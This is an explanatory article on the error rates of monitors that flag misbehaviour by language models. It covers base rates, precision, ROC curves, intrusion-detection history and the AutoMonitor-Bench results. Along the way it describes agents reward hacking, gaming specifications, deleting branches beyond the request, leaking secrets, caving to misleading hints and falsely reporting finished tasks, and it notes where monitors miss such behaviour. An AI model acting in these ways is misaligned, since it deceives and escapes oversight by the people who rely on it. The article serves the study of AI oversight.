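# False negatives and false positives in monitors that detect misbehaviour by language models

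## How a monitor's errors are defined

A monitor reviews an AI model's behaviour and flags suspected misbehaviour. The monitor may be a trained classifier, a second language model prompted for the task, or a person. Its two possible errors are misses (false negatives), where it fails to flag real misbehaviour, and false alarms (false positives), where it flags innocent behaviour. How far anyone can rely on a flag, or on the absence of one, depends on how often each error occurs.

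Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned lines of development. The agent lists the branches on the shared remote server, builds a pattern that matches some of them, and issues a command to delete those. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this example, adapted from the company's incident log, as a case its monitor should block. The request was vague, the deletion could not be undone, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

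Here the delete command is the item under review, and the decision to stop it is the flag. Whether the flag is correct depends on what the user wanted, which the monitor cannot observe directly. Anyone scoring the monitor has to determine this separately, and the best available answer is the reference label. The flag was a false positive if the user wanted the remote branches deleted. Otherwise it was a true positive, and letting the command through would have been a false negative.

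Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. The company removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command, and the agent's tool outputs, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. The corresponding checker in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also reads shortened tool outputs and can run read-only queries, according to *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Many monitors read the whole transcript, which is the record of one model run, including the model's written reasoning where it is available.

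A monitor can also work without reading any text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes a text monitor, a second language model that reads the monitored model's inputs and outputs, from a probe, a lightweight classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while generating text). Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds at which point, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their more recent use as safety monitors. Probes need little compute but are less accurate than a language model doing the same job, so developers often pair the two.

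Evaluators have to decide which of a monitor's responses count as a flag. In Claude Code, a flag blocks the command and sends the reason back to the agent, which then looks for a safer route. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) mentions halting the output, passing the case to a stronger verifier, or calling in a human reviewer. Some systems only write a log entry. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, treats a message as unflagged if the service only records it and asks nobody to act.

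### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Comparing each decision with its reference label gives four possible outcomes.

| | Misbehaviour | Innocent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Not flagged** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Each of the usual rates is one of these counts divided by its row or column total. Most of the confusion in this field comes from mixing up those totals.

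| Rate | Formula | Share of what? | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | All misbehaviour | False negative rate |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | All misbehaviour | True positive rate; 1 − miss rate |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | All innocent behaviour | False alarm rate |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | All flags | Positive predictive value |
| Bad share of unflagged items | FN / (FN + TN) | Everything not flagged | False omission rate |

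The miss rate and the false positive rate are conditional on what the model did. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores language-model monitors on these two rates. Precision and the false omission rate are conditional on what the monitor did, which is usually where the people who rely on it have to start. A reviewer who has received a flag needs to know the precision, while a developer who has received no flag needs to know the false omission rate.

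Researchers often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are false, which is 1 − precision and which statisticians call the false discovery rate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses the term this way in its tests of AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers. The researchers may have divided by the number of flags because a paper contains no obvious number of "innocent" items to divide by. This usage can mislead a reader who expects the standard meaning. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 longer instructions, its false flags on unaltered machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell more steeply, from 131 to 69, so the "false-positive rate" rose from about 9% to 13%.

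The share of flags that are false can differ widely from the false positive rate. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a monitor looked for prompts that spell out a way of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by defeating its purpose. In one setting it flagged 603 of 632 prompts, and 30 of those flags were false, so 5% of its flags were wrong and its precision was 95%. But only 56 of the 632 prompts were innocent by the study's definition, so the false positive rate was 30 out of 56, or 54%. Precision was high even though the monitor flagged nearly every prompt, because so few prompts were innocent.

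### A worked example

In real use, by contrast, misbehaviour tends to be rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, a base rate of 0.1%, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Misbehaviour | Innocent behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

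The precision is 90 / 1,089, or about 8%, so a reviewer who opens every flagged transcript finds about eleven innocent ones for each bad one. Of the 98,911 unflagged transcripts, only 10 are bad, or about one in 9,900. This is mostly due to the base rate, since 99.9% of all transcripts are innocent. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is unhelpful here because a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, higher than this monitor's 99.0%.

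Bayes's rule, the theorem for working back from evidence to its likely cause, gives the same precision without a table. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. A randomly chosen transcript is both bad and flagged with probability *r* × *b*, and both innocent and flagged with probability *f* × (1 − *b*). Precision is the first of these as a share of their sum:

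precision = *r* × *b* / [*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

= 0.9 × 0.001 / [0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999]

= 0.0009 / 0.01089 ≈ 0.083

Odds are sometimes easier to work with. Before any flag, the odds that a transcript is bad are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by *r* / *f*, which is 90 here, giving 90 to 999. The flag is strong evidence, but the odds are still low because they started so low.

With the formula, an evaluator can measure recall and the false positive rate on a test set with many bad cases, then calculate precision for a setting where bad cases are rare. *SITO* does this for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because precision on a half-and-half test set is a poor guide to what share of a moderator's flags will be correct. The calculation assumes that both rates stay the same in the new setting, but they may not. A monitor's false positive rate depends on the kind of innocent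 work it checks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the permission checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on two kinds of task. On software operations, the checkers blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the actions that the user had authorised. On tasks built around planted malicious instructions, they blocked roughly 12%, 0.7% and 13%.

### What has to be settled before counting

The four counts depend on decisions about what qualifies as misbehaviour, who supplies the reference label and what unit is counted. Changing any of these decisions can change the rates even if the monitor stays the same.

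A definition of misbehaviour can refer to the model's intent, its action or the resulting harm. Anthropic's monitor judges the action. The company lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous (excess initiative, an honest mistake, an attacker's planted instructions, or a goal of its own), and the response to all four is to block the command. A reviewer can therefore score that decision without knowing why the agent tried to delete the branches.

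Intent is much harder to score. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) considers detectors for strategic deception, the systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. The paper compares an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. Both mislead, but only the poker player deceives strategically. In one of the paper's machine learning examples, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding bias against certain nationalities and penalising any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This could be a plan to conceal the bias or a reflex left by training, and Smith and colleagues do not think the behaviour alone is enough to tell which. So it is unclear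 whether a flag on such a summary would be a true or a false positive.

A definition that ignores intent must still specify whether an attempt counts as misbehaviour if it has no effect. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a simulated task in which an agent reconciles orders with delivery records and can inflate its score, for instance by dropping difficult orders from the list. The agent attempted manipulation in 14 of 60 runs, and the attempt raised the score in 12 of those. Kezendirane counted all 14 as positives, reasoning that a monitor's job is to flag the attempt, and found that counting only the 12 did not change the conclusions. The choice of definition mattered more in the prompt-optimisation study. Most of the 30 "false" flags in that study were on prompts that told a model to cheat but that the model didn't reliably follow, so those flags were correct if the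 instruction itself counts as misbehaviour.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues took their reference labels from a benchmark that specifies which objects each task may change. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request does not mention ownership. By these labels, the three checkers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

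The researchers then added a sentence stating the permitted scope to each request and resubmitted the same recorded actions. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the share of authorised actions that the monitors blocked fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. Much of the original miss rate was therefore due to information that the benchmark's makers had and the monitors lacked. The lower figures are something of a best case, since the added sentences contained the same rules that defined the labels.

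Labelling misbehaviour by a mechanical rule avoids disputes between judges, but the rule can still mislabel cases. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied agents under pressure to reveal a secret and counted a leak whenever the exact secret appeared in an agent's output. In two runs, this rule counted a leak when an agent wrote the secret back into the protected file it came from, which was allowed. Yang, Hu and colleagues, using expert judgement instead, labelled cases in the subtlest category of their benchmark as misbehaviour only when two independent experts agreed. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the ambiguous cases, on which a monitor would probably do worst. When even experts cannot label individual cases with confidence, neither the false negative rate nor the false positive rate has a definite value.

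The unit a monitor judges can be a single action, a transcript or a whole working session. What counts as one action also has to be defined. Anthropic's classifier, for example, treats a chain of joined commands as one. The unit matters because a long run gives a monitor many opportunities to raise a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues count a harmless output as a false alarm if the monitor raises an alarm at any step, so a small false-alarm rate per step can become a large one per output.

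A monitor's false positive rate can be much higher per run than per call, as Raghav's experiment shows. One agent holds a secret, such as an access token, and another spends up to 20 rounds pressing it to reveal the secret. A probe reads the first agent's activations before each of its outputs. With a threshold set to flag 5% of benign calls to the model, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret, but a rule that halted the run at any alarm would also have stopped most of the benign runs. If a run has 20 calls and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Alarms within a run are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure will differ.

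The base rate also depends on whether the unit is an action or a session. If one action in 1,000 is bad, each session has 20 actions, and no session has more than one bad action, then one session in 50 is bad.

### The threshold and the ROC curve

Many monitors produce a suspicion score, and an operator chooses a threshold, the score at or above which the monitor flags an item. Lowering the threshold keeps every existing flag and can add new ones, some for real misbehaviour and some for innocent items, so recall and the false positive rate either rise or stay the same. Raising the threshold lowers both or leaves them unchanged. The trade-off exists because the scores of bad and innocent items overlap. If every bad item scored higher than every innocent one, a threshold between the two groups would produce no errors.

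The table below illustrates this with the 100,000 transcripts from the worked example. The middle row repeats the earlier figures, and the other two rows show invented but plausible settings of the same monitor.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 60 | about 100 | 38% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
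| Low | 97% | 5% | 97 | 4,995 | 2% |

In the bottom row, the monitor catches seven more bad transcripts than in the middle row, but it also raises about 4,000 more false flags. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a miss would do and how many flags the reviewers can handle.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. A monitor that scores at random lies on the diagonal, where it flags the same share of bad items as of innocent ones. The Codex checker was close to that line before Yang, Zhou and colleagues stated the rules, when it blocked 6 of 84 out-of-scope actions (7%) and 12 of 116 authorised ones (10%). A useful monitor's curve bends away from the diagonal towards the top left corner, where recall is high and false alarms are few. Changing the threshold only moves a monitor along its curve, so lowering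 both error rates at once requires a better monitor with a different curve.

In Kezendirane's small study, monitors had to tell manipulation from honest failure. With one set of instructions, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 4 of the 14 manipulation attempts and flagged none of the 35 honest failures. With another set, it caught 13 but also flagged 20 honest failures, so rewording the instructions had much the same effect as moving a threshold. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made fewer errors than Llama when both had the same instructions and the same log of the agent's actions. Each caught 10 of the 14 attempts, but Llama flagged 10 honest failures and Gemini flagged only one. These numbers are rough because the study had only 14 manipulation attempts.

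Better information can have the same effect as a better model. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a language model's step-by-step answers to mathematics problems, using either a separate model trained to check each step or the first model's confidence in its words. When they allowed a false alarm rate of about 30%, the separate checker caught more than 90% of the wrong answers, while the confidence signal caught only about half. The main advantage of the confidence signal is that it takes almost no extra computation.

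A monitor may reduce one type of error only by moving along the curve that trades it against the other. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues replaced the model behind Claude Code's checker with a stronger one, its misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the stronger model refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

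Researchers often compare monitors by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which does not require fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad item higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But AUROC gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. In the worked example, a false positive rate of only 1% produced eleven false flags for every true one. An operator in that position cares about the far left edge of the curve, where false positive rates are lowest, and two monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly there.

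## Computer intrusion detection and the effect of rare targets

Computer security researchers analysed the problem of rare targets decades before anyone monitored language models. An intrusion detection system reads a computer network's logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. Signature-based systems look for known patterns of attack, while anomaly-based systems learn what is normal for a user or machine and report departures from it. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson calculated how low such a system's false positive rate must be for its alarms to be reliable. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this required rate with test results from real detectors.

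### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of Unix workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, which could produce about a million audit records, or log entries, a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, which was a guess because data on real attempts were hard to get. Each attempt was assumed to affect ten records, based on an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs. That gives 20 affected records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

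Now suppose that a detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Bayes's rule gives:

precision = 1 × 0.00002 / [1 × 0.00002 + 0.00001 × 0.99998] ≈ 0.67

Axelsson grouped a day's records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each, of which two are intrusions. The detector flags both, plus about one innocent event, so two out of three alarms are real. At a recall of 70%, which Axelsson considered more realistic, precision is 58%. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day, and precision would be about 2% even with perfect recall.

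Axelsson had less evidence about how much precision a site needs. The site had one security officer, who probably had other duties, and Axelsson assumed that this person would stop taking alarms seriously if half of them were false. Nobody had run experiments on this in intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships.

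Few of the detectors tested by then had a low enough false positive rate. Axelsson compared three sets of published results and found that several systems raised false alarms 10 to 1,000 times too often. At the assumed base rate, between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real. All the anomaly-based systems fell well short of the target, while some of the others came close.

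One of the better results came from an evaluation that Lincoln Labs ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency, using simulated network traffic. When the evaluators introduced unfamiliar attacks, recall fell sharply but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the innocent traffic, unlike the attacks, had stayed the same between training and testing. If so, the test gave little evidence of how often the detectors would flag unfamiliar but innocent activity.

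### Why the false positive rate matters more than recall

The odds form of Bayes's rule, which the worked example used, shows why the requirement is so strict:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (recall / false positive rate)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a bad item than an innocent one. At Axelsson's site, the odds that an event is an intrusion are about 1 to 50,000 before any alarm, so an alarm is more likely to be right than wrong only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 50,000. Since recall cannot exceed 1, this requires a false positive rate below 1 in 50,000.

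In this formula, doubling recall raises precision exactly as much as halving the false positive rate, but the two differ in how much they can improve. A detector with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a precision of 1.4% at Axelsson's site. Perfect recall would raise that to only 2%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 10,000 would raise it to 12%, and cutting it to 1 in 100,000 would raise it to 58%.

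The table below gives the precision of a monitor with a recall of 90% at several base rates.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

Each tenfold cut in the false positive rate adds between 7 and 43 percentage points to the share of flags that are real. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add less than three points to any cell. When the false positive rate equals the base rate, slightly under half of the flags are real, so as a rule of thumb, most flags will be false unless the false positive rate is below the base rate.

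In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) applies the same arithmetic to the tools that US courts use to assess whether a defendant will commit a violent offence if released before trial. In most jurisdictions, police re-arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a "high-risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be correct half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve between 2 and 6, which would make about 6% to 16% of the labels correct.

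Pollanen also proves that rescaling a tool's scores cannot solve this. Developers often recalibrate scores so that, for example, 80% of the cases scored 0.8 turn out to be positive. But if recalibration keeps the cases in the same order, the same cases lie above the corresponding threshold, so the likelihood ratio there doesn't change. The same applies to a monitor's suspicion scores.

All of this concerns precision, and a monitor with high precision can still miss most of the misbehaviour. Axelsson pointed out that an event without an alarm is almost certainly innocent, whatever the detector's recall, and he saw no cause for concern. As in the worked example, though, this is almost entirely because intrusions are rare. If a detector missed nine out of ten intrusions, 99.998% of the unflagged events would still be innocent, about the same percentage as with no detector at all.

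Accuracy is as unhelpful at Axelsson's site as in the worked example. A detector that never raised an alarm would be about 99.998% accurate, while one that caught both daily intrusions and raised 100 false alarms would be 99.9% accurate.

Psychologists had run into this problem much earlier. Meehl and Rosen (1955) examined the tests that clinical psychologists used to classify patients, in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. If 95% of patients do not have a condition, a psychologist who says that nobody has it will be right 95% of the time. Meehl and Rosen argued that an efficient test must allow more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Readers could rarely check whether a test met this standard, because base rates were "virtually never reported".

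For a rare target, that standard requires a precision above 50%. Without the test, the best guess is that every case is negative. Acting on a true flag corrects an error in that guess, while acting on a false flag adds one, so the test increases the number of correct decisions only if true flags outnumber false ones. But the standard gives a missed break-in the same weight as a few minutes wasted on a false alarm, which few operators of a monitor would accept.

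### How well people allow for base rates

Many people judge a flag by the quality of the test and give too little weight to how rare the target is, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. The best-known evidence is a question about mammograms that the researcher David Eddy put to American physicians. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* (Hoffrage and Koller, 2015) gives a rounded version, in which 1% of women of a certain age have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. When asked how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer, 95 of 100 physicians answered 70% to 80%. The correct answer is 7.5%, because out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 without it.

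Eddy's survey was not rigorous. Galloway (2011), in *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry*, notes that Eddy described the respondents as "an informal group". But a 1978 study by Casscells and colleagues had found much the same. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, report that the study asked physicians about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. Only 18% gave the correct answer of about 2%, while 45% answered 95%.

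People who answer 95% confuse the share of healthy people who test negative with the share of positive results that are correct. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen had noticed a similar confusion among their colleagues, who tended to treat the chance that a patient with a condition shows a sign as the chance that a patient with the sign has the condition.

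Later studies suggest that "neglect" is too simple a description. Galloway asked pathologists a question with the same numbers as the mammogram problem. The median answer of the 43 consultants was 10%, close to the correct 7.5%, but individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. About a third gave half the correct figure or less, so many were too sceptical of the test.

In *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026) gave surgeons eight clinical scenarios. In one, about a wrist fracture, only 11% correctly weighed a low prior probability against a positive scan. In another, half chose the answer that made full use of the prior. A surgeon's performance in one scenario weakly predicted their performance in another.

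The format of the question also makes a large difference. In experiments that Johnson and Tubau review, about half the participants solved such problems when the numbers were counts of people, but 16% did when they were probabilities. A reviewer is therefore more likely to understand "90 of these 1,089 flags are real" than a recall, a false positive rate and a base rate given as percentages.

### When low precision is acceptable

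Axelsson showed that rare targets make precision low. A monitor with low precision can still be useful, depending on what happens after a flag. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a true flag and *C* the loss from acting on a false one. Acting on flags is worthwhile on average if precision is above *C* / (*B* + *C*). If a false flag wastes five minutes and a true one saves 500, a precision of 1% is enough.

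The break-even point can differ even between models that receive the same kind of flag. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) considers monitors that flag a suspect step in a model's reasoning so that the model can reconsider it. A false flag can disrupt sound reasoning. For one model, flagging would still improve overall accuracy even if more than 70% of the flags were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers more easily, so at least 56% to 59% of the flags had to be right for flagging to help.

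Breast cancer screening works despite low precision because it checks women in stages. Hoffrage and Koller cite figures for 200 women who attend every two years for 20 years. Doctors call 60 of them back for further examination, which clears 40. The other 20 are advised to have a biopsy, and 10 turn out to have cancer. Only one in six of the women called back has cancer, but the most invasive step is reserved for a group in which half do. Even so, the programme saves only about one of the 200 women from dying of breast cancer, and it is debatable whether that benefit justifies the false alarms. Detaining a defendant because of a single "high-risk" label is much harder to justify, because the detention comes before any further checks.

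Combining alerts can also raise precision. In the worked example with a base rate of 0.1%, a flag multiplied the odds that a transcript was bad by 90 and gave a precision of 8%. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates also flags the transcript, the odds rise by another factor of 90 and precision reaches 89%. However, requiring both flags catches only 81% of the bad transcripts. The gain in precision is smaller if the same harmless oddities set off both monitors, which seems likely when they read the same text and come from similar models.

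Operators can also wait for more evidence before they respond. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such "waiting-time policies" for intrusion alarms, on the grounds that acting on every alarm is too costly and ignoring every alarm makes the detector useless.

Finally, the target may not be rare. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. Its precision is 16% if one essay in 100 is AI-written and 95% if half are. Test sets for monitors are often closer to an even split. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), for example, pairs ethical and unethical sequences of agent actions.

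Some misbehaviour by language models is common enough for a modest monitor to be useful. For example, agents sometimes report that they have completed a task when they have not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a small classifier to detect these false reports. When set to flag 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false reports, and half of its flags were correct. These figures imply a base rate of about 7% and a likelihood ratio of only about 13. With the same likelihood ratio and a base rate of 0.1%, only about 1% of flags would be correct. Even when half of its flags are correct, the paper recommends the classifier only for choosing which runs a person should review.

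### From intrusions to language models

The same arithmetic applies to monitors of language models, because it depends only on the base rate and the two error rates. A developer that monitors 100 million innocent transcripts a day with a false positive rate of 0.01% will get about 10,000 false flags daily.

Axelsson's base rate does not carry over to language models. It was a guess about a small Unix site in the 1990s, and the rate for a language model depends on the behaviour and the setting. In Kezendirane's simulated task, agents attempted manipulation in nearly a quarter of the runs, while scheming in ordinary use may be many times rarer, so a single precision figure for "misbehaviour" would average over very different problems.

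Axelsson also expected the base rate to fall over time, because faster computers would produce more log records without attracting proportionally more intruders. With language models, each additional run gives the model another chance to misbehave, so misbehaviour may grow roughly in line with use. The base rate would then stay about the same, though the number of false flags would still grow.

Developers can also check more alarms than Axelsson's site, which had one person to read them. A second language model can read every flag and send only the most suspicious cases to people, which makes a first monitor with low precision much more practical. A true flag may also be more useful, because many users share the same model and one confirmed case can expose a tendency that affects all of them.

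Reference labels are a bigger problem for language models than they were for Axelsson, whose calculation assumed it was known which events were intrusions. People or systems that label transcripts also make errors, and the base rate affects those errors in the same way. Suppose that 1 transcript in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, and that a labeller finds every such case but also mislabels 1 innocent transcript in 1,000. About ten of every eleven transcripts labelled as misbehaviour would then be innocent. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) calls this "silent contamination" in datasets defined by a detector. If a monitor correctly left those ten transcripts unflagged, they would be counted as false negatives.

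## AutoMonitor-Bench and the base rate built into a test set

Monitors are hard to test when misbehaviour is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a researcher would have to label about 100,000 transcripts to find 100 bad ones. Researchers therefore often build test sets in which misbehaviour is common. AutoMonitor-Bench, which Yang, Hu and colleagues made for testing language-model monitors, pairs each of its 1,505 cases of misbehaviour with an innocent case, so its base rate is 50%.

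### Three categories of misbehaviour

In each case, the monitor reads a task and a response, sometimes including the model's reasoning, and decides whether the response contains misbehaviour.

Safety and permission violations are the largest category, with 586 pairs. Most of these pairs consist of two programs for the same task, one secure and one with a security hole. The rest are pairs of answers to harmful requests, taken from an older dataset in which people had marked the answer they preferred. The preferred answer was only judged better than the other one, so some of the "innocent" answers may still be objectionable.

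Sycophancy and bias (481 pairs) covers models that abandon a correct answer because of a misleading hint. The researchers asked mathematics, science and moral questions with and without a hint, such as a colleague's opinion or a data field containing a wrong answer. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it, which excludes ordinary mistakes.

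Specification gaming (438 pairs) largely overlaps with reward hacking. The researchers took questions from existing tests of programming, incident response and professional judgement, and added a temptation, such as a note that the system accepts the model's report on whether its tests passed. Responses that gave in to the temptation counted as misbehaviour, and the rest as innocent. The two experts who had to agree on these labels were PhD students trained in psychology and data science, but some of the questions concern firewalls or patient confidentiality.

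### Results by model and category

AutoMonitor-Bench tested 22 models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open. Most were cheap, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest miss rates, while GPT-oss-120b and Grok 4 Fast raised the fewest false alarms.

Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to flag more innocent cases (the correlation was −0.54), as would happen if equally good monitors used different thresholds. But the monitors also differed in quality, since Llama 3.1 8B had the highest false positive rate of the 22 and still missed more misbehaviour than seven other models.

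The paper gives exact rates by category for four monitors. Each cell below shows the miss rate, then the false positive rate, when the monitor could answer only true or false.

| Monitor | Safety and permissions | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% | 36% / 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% | 17% / 41% |
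| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% | 15% / 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% | 30% / 39% |

Three of the four monitors missed sycophancy most often, and all four raised the fewest false alarms in that category. Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that the effect of a hint is spread through the reasoning, leaving no single passage for a monitor to flag.

On specification gaming, DeepSeek-V3 caught 90% of the bad responses but flagged 65% of the innocent ones. Both kinds of response answer the same requests, which tempt a model to misbehave, so the monitor may have been reacting to the temptation in the request. Few ordinary requests are written to tempt a model, so false positive rates in everyday use could be much lower than on this benchmark.

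### Asking for evidence and giving examples

The researchers also tried two longer prompts. One required the monitor to name the type of misbehaviour and quote the offending passage, and the other first showed the monitor a few labelled examples. The table gives the overall miss rate and false positive rate for each prompt.

| Monitor | True or false only | With evidence | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
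| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

Asking for evidence reduced misses for all four monitors but raised false alarms for three of them. This is surprising because the prompt told monitors to be conservative and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient. But it also asked them to look for anything that "could degrade safety or reliability", which is a broader target. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the broader target from that of having to quote evidence.

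Adding examples to the prompt made GPT-4o-mini and Gemini flag more and DeepSeek-V3 flag less. Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly reduces one type of error while increasing the other. Qwen3-14B is an exception, since the evidence prompt reduced both of its error rates, and examples lowered its false alarm rate by ten points without adding misses.

The change made Gemini a worse monitor for rare misbehaviour. Its recall rose from 85% to 93%, but its likelihood ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.6, so each flag became weaker evidence of misbehaviour.

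### Fine-tuning on some categories and testing on others

Next, the researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor. They used 153,581 training examples covering safety violations and sycophancy, but left out specification gaming to test whether training on easily produced misbehaviour helps a monitor detect less obvious kinds. The table gives miss rates and false positive rates on two of the six test groups.

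| Training data | Insecure code | Specification gaming in code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% / 29% | 49% / 35% |
| Insecure code only | 0% / 3% | 86% / 6% |
| Sycophancy questions only | 21% / 67% | 7% / 89% |
| All training data | 0% / 2% | 70% / 7% |

Training on insecure code nearly eliminated the monitor's errors on insecure code, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophancy questions produced a monitor that flagged almost everything. Even after training on all the data, the monitor missed 70% of specification gaming in code, up from 49% before training. The researchers describe this as a failure to generalise.

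That description leaves out the false positive rate, which fell from 35% to 7%. Randomly discarding four-fifths of the untrained model's flags would also bring its false positive rate down to 7%, but it would then catch only about 10% of the specification gaming, compared with the trained model's 30%. The trained model may simply have become stricter about what it flags, and comparing the two models at one threshold each cannot show which ranks cases better.

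The difference is larger for Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained the same way. Its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 43% to 78%, while its false positive rate fell from 47% to 0.7%. At a base rate of 1%, precision would rise from about 1% to about 24%. The 0.7% is rough, because it corresponds to one or two false alarms in only about 150 innocent cases of this kind.

### What a half-bad test set can measure

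With 1,505 cases of misbehaviour, AutoMonitor-Bench can measure overall recall to within a few percentage points. Because the cases are paired, each topic appears equally often among the misbehaving and benign cases, so a monitor cannot score well by flagging certain topics. Accuracy is also more informative than it would be if misbehaviour were rare, since a monitor that never flags anything scores only 50%.

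Precision, by contrast, has to be recalculated for the base rate in use. The table applies Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall recall of 85% and false positive rate of 36% to 100,000 transcripts at three base rates.

| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42,500 | 18,000 | 70% | 0.77 |
| 1% | 850 | 35,640 | 2.3% | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 85 | 35,964 | 0.2% | 0.005 |

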